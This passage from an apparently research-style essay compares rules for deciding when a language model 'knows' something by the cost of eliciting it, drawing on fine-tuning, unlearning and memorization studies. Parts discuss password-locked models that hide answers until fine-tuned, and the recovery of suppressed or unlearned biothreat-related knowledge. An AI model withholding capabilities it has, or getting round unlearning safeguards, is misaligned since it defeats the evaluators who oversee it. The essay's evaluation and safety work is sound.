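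Those models also differed in how their developers had pretrained them. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources for the ideal experiment, which would vary only model size. They instead retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks at intervals during pretraining. The intrinsic dimension kept falling while the model's size stayed the same. A budget based only on parameter count would not reflect this change.

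### Reasoning with 13 trained parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that combines fixed random matrices and trains only the weight given to each one. Many layers can share the same weights, so the adapter can have as few as one trained parameter at any model size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on grade-school mathematics after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters.

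The improvement is hard to judge from that score alone, because the paper reports the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The paper's averages over six mathematics benchmarks allow a better comparison between sizes. The table uses those averages to show the share of full fine-tuning's gain that each adapter recovered.

| 3-billion-parameter model: trained parameters | Gain recovered | 7-billion-parameter model: trained parameters | Gain recovered |
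|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% |
| 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% |
| 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% |
| 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% |

The larger model recovered 87% of the gain with 196 trained parameters, while the smaller one needed about 500. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family and suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need to train only a handful for many tasks. One explanation they offer is that the models already have the necessary knowledge and only have to change their style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

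The number of trained parameters a model needed also depended on its family. Llama models needed around ten times as many as Qwen models to perform equally well, so under a size-based budget, a Qwen model could pass while a Llama model of the same size failed. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Their results are limited to mathematics. The training method mattered too, as training on written solutions took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did.

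### Exceptions to the trend

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained similar adapters on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With 16 trained parameters and ordinary reinforcement learning, the base Qwen2.5 model gained 14.8 points on grade-school mathematics at 7 billion parameters and 4.8 points at 1.5 billion. These gains are for randomly sampled answers, and were only 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively, when the models always chose the most likely next token.

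Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% with random sampling and 88.0% when it chose the most likely tokens. This change improved its score more than training 16 parameters did. Among versions specialized in mathematics, training raised the smaller model's score by 17.1 points and the larger model's by 14.2 when both chose the most likely tokens, but the smaller model started 27 points lower and had more room to improve.

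The training data can also reverse the trend. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems with solutions written in 14 ways. They recorded the smallest adapter that reached a set accuracy on the training problems.

| Form of the solutions | Gemma 3 1B, 24.3% bar | Gemma 3 4B, 63.0% bar |
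|---|---|---|
| Programs that a computer runs | 1.03 million | 1.49 million |
| Explanations from a larger Gemma model | 7.34 million | 2.05 million |
| Very short, mostly equations | 31 million | 533 million |

The larger model needed fewer parameters than the smaller one to learn from full explanations, but 17 times as many to learn from very short ones. It also had to reach a much higher accuracy, so we can't infer from this comparison how the number of parameters needed for the same accuracy changes with model size. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger models compress good explanations more efficiently, while smaller ones may fall back on simple memorization when explanations are poor.

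No exponent fits every case, and a theoretical analysis by Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, helps explain why. In their analysis, the number of random directions training needs to reach a low loss depends on how sharply the loss rises in different directions, and on how far away and in which direction a good solution lies. Two models of equal size can differ in all of these.

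### Making absent facts known by enlarging the model

A rising budget can increase what a model counts as knowing even if pretraining added nothing relevant. Suppose the budget is 0.1% of the parameters. With 2 bits stored per parameter and 50 bits per fact, a model with 7 billion parameters has room for

(7 × 10⁶ × 2) / 50 = 280,000 new facts.

A model with 700 billion parameters has room for 28 million. The table shows how other rules would change the same starting budget.

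| Rule | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (γ = 1) | 280,000 facts | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 280,000 | 890,000 | 2.8 million |
| Fixed (γ = 0) | 280,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| Falling (γ = −0.5) | 280,000 | 89,000 | 28,000 |

An investigator might have a list of a million facts about invented companies like the one in case 5. The proportional rule would let the investigator teach the whole list to the largest model but not to the smallest. If the test used the same facts, only the largest model would count as knowing them.

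Held-out questions prevent this for unrelated facts, but not when new questions reuse what the investigator taught. Teaching an invented language with 400,000 words takes 20 million bits at 50 bits per word, which exceeds the smallest model's budget of 14 million bits but not the largest model's budget of 1.4 billion. The test sentences can all be new and still use only words from the training set, so the largest model would count as knowing a language that no model had seen before that training.

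If the budget rises with model size, a developer can raise it without making the model more capable, by adding billions of parameters that have no effect on the output. Under a rule where the budget falls with size, the same parameters would lower it, and the model might no longer count as knowing things it knew before the change. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the rule also has to specify whether N counts all the parameters or only those in use.

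### Holding more or adapting more easily

A fixed budget avoids these problems, but it doesn't show why larger models pass more tests. They may hold more information, or they may need less training to use what they hold. Suppose accuracy is the share of answers a model holds multiplied by the share that elicitation recovers, with made-up figures:

| Model | Answers held | Share recovered | Accuracy |
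|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Large, adapts more easily | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Large, holds more | 95% | 80% | 76% |

With a bar of 70%, both large models pass, but only one of them holds more than the small model.

Someone who defines knowledge by elicitation cost could accept this, since an answer that is easier to elicit should count as known more readily. But a model that adapts easily may also be easier to teach, in which case the same low cost is weaker evidence that a large model already had the answers.

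The same limitation applies to the information measure from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which is the difference in program length with and without the model. The length without the model doesn't depend on which model is being measured, so whatever makes a model easier to adapt with a short program also increases its measured information.

Hernandez and colleagues get closer to separating the two by comparing each pretrained model with an untrained one of the same size. When Python data was scarce, making the untrained models larger gave no benefit, but the pretrained models kept improving with size. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but pretraining could have made the larger models better at learning as well as given them more information about code.

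### An experiment with identical implanted facts

Researchers could separate content from adaptability by giving models of different sizes the same new facts:

1. Choose models from one family and write varied biographies of several thousand invented people.
2. Train each model on the biographies until it completes their sentences with the same accuracy, say 95%. Larger models may need fewer passes, so the researchers should match the accuracy instead of the amount of training.
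3. Fine-tune each model on questions about half the people, test it on the other half, and record the smallest cost that reaches the bar.
4. Run the same test on real facts from pretraining, using questions of the same form.
5. Repeat the third step with people whose biographies the model never read. Accuracy on the held-out half should stay near guessing. Separately, measure what it costs to teach each model an invented rule, such as a cipher.

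Step 3 measures adaptability while holding content roughly equal, and step 4 measures the combined effect of content and adaptability. Suppose the results, measured in labelled examples, were as follows.

| Test | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted facts | 400 | 100 | 4 times |
| Real facts | 1,600 | 100 | 16 times |

Easier adaptation would explain a fourfold reduction in the cost for real facts. The remaining factor of four would come from differences in what the models had learned about those facts, including how well they had stored them. If both costs fell fourfold, there would be no evidence that the larger model had learned more about them.

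The models would not be perfectly matched. Two models can complete sentences equally accurately without storing the facts equally well, because a model can tie a detail to the surrounding text instead of the person's name, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. Facts added after pretraining may also be easier or harder to elicit than older ones. Mixing the biographies into the pretraining data would address this, but would require pretraining a new model at every size.

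The results for implanted facts could also set the exponent in a size-based budget. A fourfold reduction for a tenfold increase in size gives γ ≈ −0.6, so a budget of 400 examples at 1 billion parameters would fall to 100 at 10 billion. But if the number of examples needed to teach the cipher fell from 200 to 20 over the same range, both budgets would be too large, because each would be enough to teach the cipher to a model of that size.

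## Budgets set by the cost of teaching the same thing

A hundred labelled examples are enough to teach a model an invented cipher but may be too few to elicit what it knows about medicine. The budget for each subject therefore has to depend on how many examples it takes to teach that subject. Under this rule, an answer counts as known if eliciting it takes clearly fewer examples than teaching it to a model that lacks it.

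Let C(M, Q, δ) be the elicitation cost as before, and C(B, Q, δ) the cost of bringing a baseline system B, which lacks the answers, to the same performance bar. Then

savings = (C(B, Q, δ) − C(M, Q, δ)) / C(B, Q, δ),

and the model knows the answers if its savings are at least some minimum s. A model that needs 200 labelled examples where the baseline needs 2,000 has savings of 90%.

The investigator still has to choose s and should leave room for measurement error. If each of those counts could be wrong by a factor of two, the true savings could be between 60% and 97.5%. The model would pass if s were 50%, but the result would be uncertain if s were 90%.

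### Savings in the study of memory

The measure comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), begins with the common view that thoughts which have left consciousness have not "absolutely ceased to exist". Someone who can't recite a list may still retain part of it, and a recall test would miss this. Ebbinghaus therefore measured how much less time it took to learn the list again. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula as

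Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L,

where L is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn the list at first, and L_t is what it takes to relearn it after a delay t. If the list takes 10 minutes the first time and 5 the second, savings are 0.5. They are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 1 if the person still knows the whole list.

Ebbinghaus mostly used nonsense syllables, which are more uniform than words, and checked his findings with poems. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The results were similar to Ebbinghaus's.

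Language models present the same difficulty. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability may look exactly like an absent one before any fine-tuning. The speed of relearning can distinguish the two. Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models recovered their old ability in 100 to about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model needed 4,500, a saving of 33% to 98%.

Ebbinghaus could measure L directly because the same person learned the same list twice. A language model learns most facts during pretraining, along with everything else, so nobody knows how much training each one took. The investigator has to estimate L from a different system, and most of the problems with this rule come from that substitution.

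### Information as a difference in program length

In bits, the same comparison gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of the information that a model contains about a task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program without the model, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest one with it. Dividing I by C(T_δ) therefore gives the savings as a fraction of C(T_δ).

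Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove two limits, each accurate to within a small constant. The information can't be negative, because a program with access to a model can ignore it. It also can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the model, because a program without the model could include that description. If a short program generated a network's random weights from a seed, that program and the seed are a short description of the network, so it contains almost no information about French, even though someone could train it to speak the language.

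The definition gives odd results for tasks that are easy to program. One line of Python adds any two numbers, so no model can contain more than a few hundred bits of information about addition. A program that passes the sum to a model may be no shorter than one that adds the numbers itself. The savings are then zero, and even a model that adds perfectly doesn't count as knowing how to add. If the investigator counted labelled examples instead, and used an untrained network as the baseline, the same model would easily qualify.

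### Ten thousand yes-or-no questions

The calculation is more useful for a task with no short program. Suppose the task is to answer a fixed set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern, so storing all the answers takes 10,000 bits. A program that has to get only 90% of them right can be shorter.

To see how much shorter, imagine adding a list of the 1,000 questions that the program gets wrong. The program and the list together determine every answer, so they must take at least 10,000 bits between them. The list takes about

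10,000 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 4,690 bits,

which leaves at least 5,310 bits for the program.

If a 4,000-bit program reaches 90% with the model's help, at least 1,310 bits must have come from the model, or about 25% of the 5,310 needed. This holds even if the programmer saw every answer beforehand, because the 4,000 bits include everything the programmer passed on.

Real answers often follow patterns. If 9,000 of the 10,000 answers are "yes", a tiny program that always outputs "yes" scores 90%, and the 4,000-bit program's success is no evidence that the model knew anything. The pattern can also be less obvious. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public four-option test where guessing would score 25%. The test covers biology that can serve as a stand-in for knowledge about biological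 weapons. For one of their own tests, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

The comparison therefore has to be with the shortest program that does the task without the model. The answer list, or an ordinary program for the task, can be far longer than teaching requires.

### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

Researchers have applied a similar rule to memorized text. Anyone can get a capable model to output a passage by putting the whole passage in the prompt and asking for it back. If a much shorter prompt also works, the rest of the passage presumably came from the model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text as

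ACR = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly.

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" counts a text from the training data as memorized if its adversarial compression ratio (ACR) exceeds a threshold τ, set to 1 in the experiments. The ACR is the text's length in tokens divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, and the savings are 1 − 1/ACR. A 30-token quotation whose shortest such prompt is 6 tokens long has an ACR of 5 and savings of 80%.

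Their algorithm starts with five random tokens and adjusts them with a gradient-guided search. If the prompt works, the algorithm tries one token fewer, and if the prompt fails, it tries five more. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data, 47% of famous quotations passed the test, compared with 11% of paraphrased versions. Random strings of tokens never passed, and neither did sentences from news articles published after the training data ended.

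The test also detects text that a model no longer produces when prompted normally. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about invented authors, then tried to make it unlearn some of the answers. After 16 unlearning steps, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them. A version of Llama 2 that other researchers trained to forget Harry Potter still had nearly as much compressible text from the books as before.

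A ratio just above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens don't all carry the same amount of information. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, while a token of predictable prose might take only 2 or 3 bits to encode. In principle, a short prompt could therefore contain all the information in a longer text. The results for unseen news suggest that this rarely happens with the models tested.

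Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds that come closer to measuring the cost without the model. One is the compression ratio that SMAZ, a program for compressing short texts, achieves. Many fewer texts pass this threshold. Another is the ratio achieved by a language model that never saw the text.

Their definition also has an awkward exception. The very short prompt "Count from 1 to 1000" makes a chat model output a very long text, and they leave such cases outside their scope. Comparing the prompt with the shortest program that produces the same text resolves this case, since about 20 characters of Python print the same numbers.

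### Relearning after unlearning or filtering

Experiments on removing knowledge from models come closest to what Ebbinghaus did. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They also applied circuit-breaking to the unfiltered model to suppress what it had learned. They then tried to restore the biology knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps.

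The filtered models remained resistant to this training throughout the experiment, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. If that ratio holds for reaching a fixed level of performance, the suppressed knowledge has savings of more than 90%. Fully teaching the filtered models may take even more training, because the experiment stopped after 10,000 steps.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression in the circuit-broken models but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. The text was unrelated to the test, so it can't have taught the circuit-broken models much of what they recovered.

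O'Brien and colleagues warn that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of each model's training data, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make. An investigator who counts steps may therefore reach a very different estimate of the effort needed to teach the same thing than one who counts expert work.

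In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared models that behaved the same but had been trained differently. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

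The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text, which might explain part of its advantage. But the outcome was the same in an arithmetic version of the experiment, in which both models trained for the same number of steps. The model that wasn't supposed to learn multiplication and division trained on extra English text instead of those problems.

Savings can also shrink gradually. Lee and colleagues damaged the weights of an unlearned model by mixing in noise,

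new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise,

and then repaired the model by training it to copy its undamaged version. Here α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β the strength of the noise. The larger α was, the more slowly the model relearned. For Korean, α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. This fits the view that relearning is fast because the weights still contain part of the old ability.

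### Estimating the cost without the model

Outside such experiments, the teaching cost is usually unknown. Measured in bits, it is the length of the shortest program that does the task without a trained model, which is hard even to estimate. For grade-school mathematics, that program would have to understand and solve word problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot measure a model's information directly, and their experiments estimate only the length of the shortest program that can use the model.

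Working programs give only upper limits on the two lengths, so the difference between them can be too large or too small. Suppose the best known programs take 1 million bits without the model and 4,000 with it, a saving of 99.6%. If someone then finds a 5,000-bit program that doesn't need the model, the saving drops to 20%.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing the answers. If they choose 10,000 yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin and add them to the pretraining text, almost certainly no program much shorter than 5,310 bits will get 90% of them right without the model. They then know in advance roughly how many bits it takes to teach the answers, which isn't guaranteed for facts about the real world.

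Another option is to replace both program lengths with something computable. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho treat a capability as helpful for a dataset if it shortens the shortest program that generates the labels. They can't compute that length either, so they use the minimum description length (MDL) of the labels, which is the total number of bits one party sends another to communicate them. An investigator could calculate the MDL of the same labels with a pretrained model and with a baseline. If the pretrained model needed 1,500 bits and the baseline needed 6,000, the savings would be 75%. The result would still depend on the training algorithm and the baseline.

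### Three possible baselines

Suppose a model needs 200 labelled examples to pass a biology test. The figures in the table are made up for illustration.

| Baseline | Examples needed to teach it | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same size | 10 million | 99.998% |
| Model of the same size trained without biology text | 2,000 | 90% |
| Smaller model trained on the same text | 400 | 50% |

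The untrained network has to learn language before it can learn any biology. With this baseline, the savings include everything that pretraining taught the model about language, so almost any written test would show high savings. The teaching cost may also be impossible to measure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B to score only 1.1% on mathematics, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so they would have no baseline cost at a threshold of 60%.

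The smaller model has the opposite problem, because it may already know some of the biology. If both models know the subject equally well, the savings could be zero. Comparing the two models shows how much easier it is to elicit answers from the larger one, but the smaller model doesn't meet the requirement that the baseline lack the answers.

A model trained without the relevant text fits the definition best, but producing one takes a lot of compute. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, but training each filtered model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. To test another subject, an investigator has to filter the text and train a model again.

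Someone also has to decide which text is relevant. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents because they contained suspect terms. Removing too little leaves some of the answers in the baseline's training data, while removing too much can take out useful background, which raises the teaching cost and exaggerates the savings. It may be impossible to build such a baseline for grammar or simple arithmetic, which appear throughout ordinary text.

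### Differences and ratios

An investigator who knows both costs still has to choose between the number of bits saved and the share saved. The two measures can rank the same tasks in opposite orders, as three made-up cases show.

| Task | Bits without the model | Bits with the model | Bits saved | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 1 billion | 1 million | 999 million | 99.9% |
| Short quiz | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 99.9% |
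| Legal exam | 1 billion | 100 million | 900 million | 90% |

The quiz and the medical exam have the same savings, although the model contributes 100,000 times as many bits to the medical exam. The model also contributes far more bits to the legal exam than to the quiz, but the legal exam has lower savings. If the rule requires savings of 95%, the quiz passes and the legal exam fails. If it requires the model to contribute at least a million bits, the results are reversed.

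A requirement in bits excludes anything small, however well the model knows it, and a requirement on savings can allow a lot of teaching. At 90% savings, the legal exam still takes 100 million bits, enough to teach 2 million facts of 50 bits each.

The percentage saved also changes when both programs need the same extra code. The scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to run a model without any adaptation took 2,952 bits. Adding 3,000 bits to both programs in the quiz example cuts the percentage saved from 99.9% to 77% but doesn't change the number of bits saved. Publishing both programs' costs lets readers calculate either measure, but anyone writing a yes-or-no definition of knowledge still has to choose one.

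### General skill and prior knowledge

A more basic objection is that skilled learners learn new things faster. Someone who speaks Spanish will probably learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only Korean, even without knowing any Portuguese beforehand. High savings may therefore reflect a model's aptitude rather than anything it knew about the subject.

Suppose a capable model can work out the key to the invented cipher from 100 sentences with their translations, while an untrained network needs a million. The savings are 99.99%, even though the model could not have known the key beforehand, because the investigator had only just made it up.

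A defender can reply that this is the wrong baseline. A second model with the same general skills would also need about 100 sentences, so the savings would be zero. Counting bits has a similar effect, because any program has to include the 88-bit key, whether or not it uses a model.

The filtered biology models come close to such a baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on unrelated benchmarks, and the models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Poor reading or reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain their resistance to fine-tuning.

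But models with equal scores can still respond differently to training, as the experiments on short training runs showed. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on biology documents deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores on the real test often went up unexpectedly. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test, so some of the gain from relearning may not come from learning the facts.

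For broad skills, the distinction between aptitude and knowledge is unclear. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their vocabulary, so part of a Spanish speaker's advantage in learning Portuguese is information about Portuguese. That information adds to the savings only if the baseline wasn't trained on Spanish. The investigator's choice of baseline therefore partly determines what counts as knowledge of Portuguese.

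One possible correction is to measure the model's advantage over the baseline on invented material and divide it out. If the model needs a tenth as much training as the baseline to learn real facts and half as much to learn invented ones, a fivefold advantage remains, and the savings fall from 90% to 80%. This assumes that general skill helps equally with both kinds of material. That is doubtful if the invented facts are as meaningless as Ebbinghaus's syllables, since there is little in them for a skilled learner to use.

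## Five test cases judged under each rule

The table below applies six rules to the five cases. The costs are made up for the example 7-billion-parameter model, although some follow the experiments described earlier. Each cell gives the lowest cost of any procedure that reaches a 70% performance threshold. Procedures may include ordinary programs as well as the model.

Three of the rules need more detail:

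- **Compute per answer:** the limit is 10¹³ FLOP, about seven direct answers of 100 tokens. Fine-tuning on labels that people supply is free, but the model may not work out answers in advance.
- **1% of pretraining:** the limit is 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the set-up and 1,000 answers together.
- **Cheaper than teaching:** the model has to save at least 50% of the bits that a comparable model without the answers would need.

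| Case | 100 labels | 10¹³ FLOP per answer | 10,000 bits | 10 human hours | 1% of pretraining | Cheaper than teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfamiliar format | 3: pass | 6 × 10¹²: pass | 4,300: pass | 1: pass | under 0.001%: pass | saves 99%: pass |
| 2. Suppressed answers | 5 or 300: depends | 1.4 × 10¹²: pass | 3,800 or 63,000: depends | 4 or 17: depends | under 0.001%: pass | saves 90%: pass |
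| 3. Facts in one direction | 3: pass | 1.4 × 10¹⁶: fail | 5,000: pass | 3: pass | 0.02%: pass | saves 94%: pass |
| 4. Factoring | 0: pass | 10¹⁴: fail | 340: pass | 1: pass | under 0.001%: pass | saves 0%: fail |
| 5. Invented company | no amount is enough: fail | no amount is enough: fail | no amount is enough: fail | no amount is enough: fail | fail, but 0.005% with documents: pass | saves 0%: fail |

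### Format and suppression

The format case passes every rule because three solved examples in the prompt are enough. Those examples make up only about 600 of the 4,300 bits. The rest is the script that runs the model, which was 3,704 bits long in the prompting experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Even this case would fail a limit of 3,000 bits, so a limit in bits has to leave room for code that contains no information about the subject.

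For suppressed answers, the lower figures assume that the model writes an explanation, and the higher figures assume that it answers multiple-choice questions. These assumptions are based on the password-locked models, which often needed one demonstration for long answers but a few hundred for exam questions. Five written explanations fit within the limits of 100 labels, 10,000 bits and ten hours, while 300 exam answers exceed all three. Raising the label limit from 100 to 300 would reverse the label rule's verdict on the exam answers without any change to the model.

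The other three rules give the same result for both versions. Once fine-tuning has restored the answers, each answer takes the usual amount of compute. The fine-tuning uses a tiny share of the compute used in pretraining, even with 100 passes over the 300 examples. A comparable model not trained on text about locks would need about ten times as many bits, so both versions also pass the teaching rule.

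### Reversed facts

A short program can run the forward search described earlier. It has the model list public figures and their mothers, then searches the list for the name in the question. A few labels are enough to set the format. The program stays short because the model supplies the names; storing 10,000 names at 20 bits each would take 200,000 bits.

Asking the model about 10,000 people takes 10,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1,400 times the limit per answer. Even if the program repeats this for all 1,000 test questions, it uses only 0.02% of pretraining compute. A program without the model would have to store the family relationships, which might take 90,000 bits, so the case also passes the teaching rule.

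The case fails on compute only because the rules ban preparing answers in advance. If an investigator could invert the list and keep the result, the 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP would be needed only once, and looking up each later answer would take little compute.

The inverted list can't be more accurate than the forward answers it is built from. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that in Berglund and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of forward questions about celebrities' parents but only 33% of reversed ones. With the same forward accuracy, an inverted list could reach about 79%, which meets a 70% threshold but not a 90% one.

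Different training can make reversed answers available without the search. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on forward facts together with statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The model then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone, even though the added statements contain no information about who is related to whom.

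The explanation comes from a simplified one-layer network. When it learns only forward facts, the weights that would hold the reversed facts stay at zero, so it gives every candidate the same score. The added statements require each name to point to itself. Training favors the simplest weights that satisfy all the examples, and these include the reversed links. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models may do only roughly.

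This result doesn't show that a model trained on forward facts alone has the reversed ones, because the extra statements changed what the model stored. At 50%, the method would also fall below the threshold used here.

### Factoring

Factoring has the same structure as the reversed facts, because it is the inverse of an easy task, multiplying two primes. A program that tries every divisor is 340 bits long, needs no labels and takes a person less than an hour to write, so factoring passes the rules that count labels, bits and hours.

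That program would never finish, but faster methods exist, such as the quadratic sieve. Suppose it factors a 100-digit number in 10¹⁴ operations, which takes about three hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁰ a second. This is ten times the limit per answer, but 1,000 such answers take far less than 1% of pretraining compute. If the limit per answer were 10¹⁵ FLOP, factoring would pass under that limit too.

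Multiplication fails the teaching rule under any of these limits because the same programs work without the model. The reversed facts pass because their forward answers come from the model.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes a similar point about a waterfall. Some philosophers have argued that anyone could interpret a waterfall's motion as playing chess by labelling its states suitably. The essay replies that working out those labels would almost certainly require solving the chess problem, so a program that consulted the waterfall could play just as well without it. It concludes that such a claim is meaningful only if the translation uses methods too weak to solve the problem alone. For elicitation, this would permit only procedures that could not answer the questions without the model.

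The essay also describes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. If the limit on effort falls between what the two questions require, the same fact counts as both known and unknown. The essay suggests asking instead whether someone can answer a whole family of such questions in reasonable time. This avoids the contradiction because a person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

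Defining elicitation cost for classes of questions has the same effect. Under the compute limit, the model in case 3 knows who A's mother is but not whose mother B is. This verdict applies to a way of asking the question, which may not satisfy someone who thinks of knowledge as a store of facts.

### The invented company

The company's arbitrary facts fail every rule when their answers are held out. The verdict on the 1% budget changes if the investigator may train on documents about the company. Suppose there are 10,000 facts, each document uses 100 tokens to state one, and the model reads every document 100 times:

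10,000 × 100 × 100 = 10⁸ tokens

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is 0.005% of pretraining compute, so a 1% budget would cover it 200 times. The model would pass a test on facts it had just read for the first time.

Allowing documents would weaken other rules as well. Documents aren't labelled questions, so they don't count towards a limit of 100 labels. A person might copy them in minutes, and the finished model would answer with little compute. A limit of 10,000 bits excludes documents containing 10,000 facts, which take 500,000 bits at 50 bits each. But the investigator could still teach the model 100 facts and test it on those. Only the teaching rule excludes documents however few facts they contain, because a comparable model would need the same documents.

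### A curve or a threshold

Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave open whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% accuracy would count as a superficial change to a model, because they see no principled way to choose a single budget and performance bar. Instead, they plot the best score they found at each program length, so readers can set their own limits on length and score. For example, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

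A curve avoids the arbitrary verdict on suppressed exam answers. It would show that the model needs 63,000 bits to reach 70%, and people who prefer different budgets could agree on that. But it may not settle which of two models knows more. If one model scores 60% with 5,000 bits and 65% with a million, and another scores 40% and 90% with the same budgets, their ranking depends on the budget.

A curve also omits whatever its unit doesn't measure. The curve for factoring reaches 100% at a length of 340 bits, which looks like nearly perfect knowledge. An investigator would have to add running time as another dimension to see the problem.

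Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, avoids choosing a threshold in a different way, by considering how quickly that amount grows as questions get longer. Trying every possible divisor of a number takes ten times as long for each two digits added to it, while the time needed for ordinary multiplication grows much more slowly. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* uses this difference to explain why knowing the rules of arithmetic doesn't mean knowing all their consequences.

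A test based on growth works less well for a fixed set of questions. According to the essay, perfect play on a standard chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps. That number is enormous but fixed, so a theory of growth can't rule it out. Questions about people's mothers also have no natural length to increase. The essay also expresses doubt that complexity theory has come close to a satisfying account of knowledge.

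Some uses require a yes or no. If someone accuses a model of withholding an answer it knew, you can't tell from a curve whether the accusation is true. The ELK problem also requires a yes or no, because a solution fails if the model gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The word "unambiguously" makes that condition easier to apply. Christiano and colleagues recommend mostly ignoring borderline cases and looking for clear failures. An investigator could do this with two limits, counting answers as known if they take at most 10 labels, as unknown if they take more than 1,000, and as undecided in between. Suppressed explanations would then be known and suppressed exam answers undecided. Measuring 290 labels instead of 310 would not change the verdict. Someone still has to choose both limits, but fewer verdicts depend on the exact choice.

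### Letting the use set the budget

The purpose of a test can determine which kinds of elicitation effort matter. Greenblatt and colleagues say informally that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. In a test of French vocabulary, a prompt could reasonably ask for a professional translator's work but not include a French-English dictionary.

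This definition is meant for capabilities that people could misuse through a developer's service, or that a misaligned model could use. It leaves out capabilities that take fine-tuning to elicit, which matter when people have the weights. A suppressed ability that no reasonable prompt brings out could therefore count as absent from an online service and present in a downloadable model, even if the weights were identical.

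Other purposes lead to different rules:

- **Releasing weights:** the question is how much easier the model makes a harmful task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring the information the model contains about the task, because if this is low, releasing the weights doesn't make the task easier. That is a comparison with teaching.
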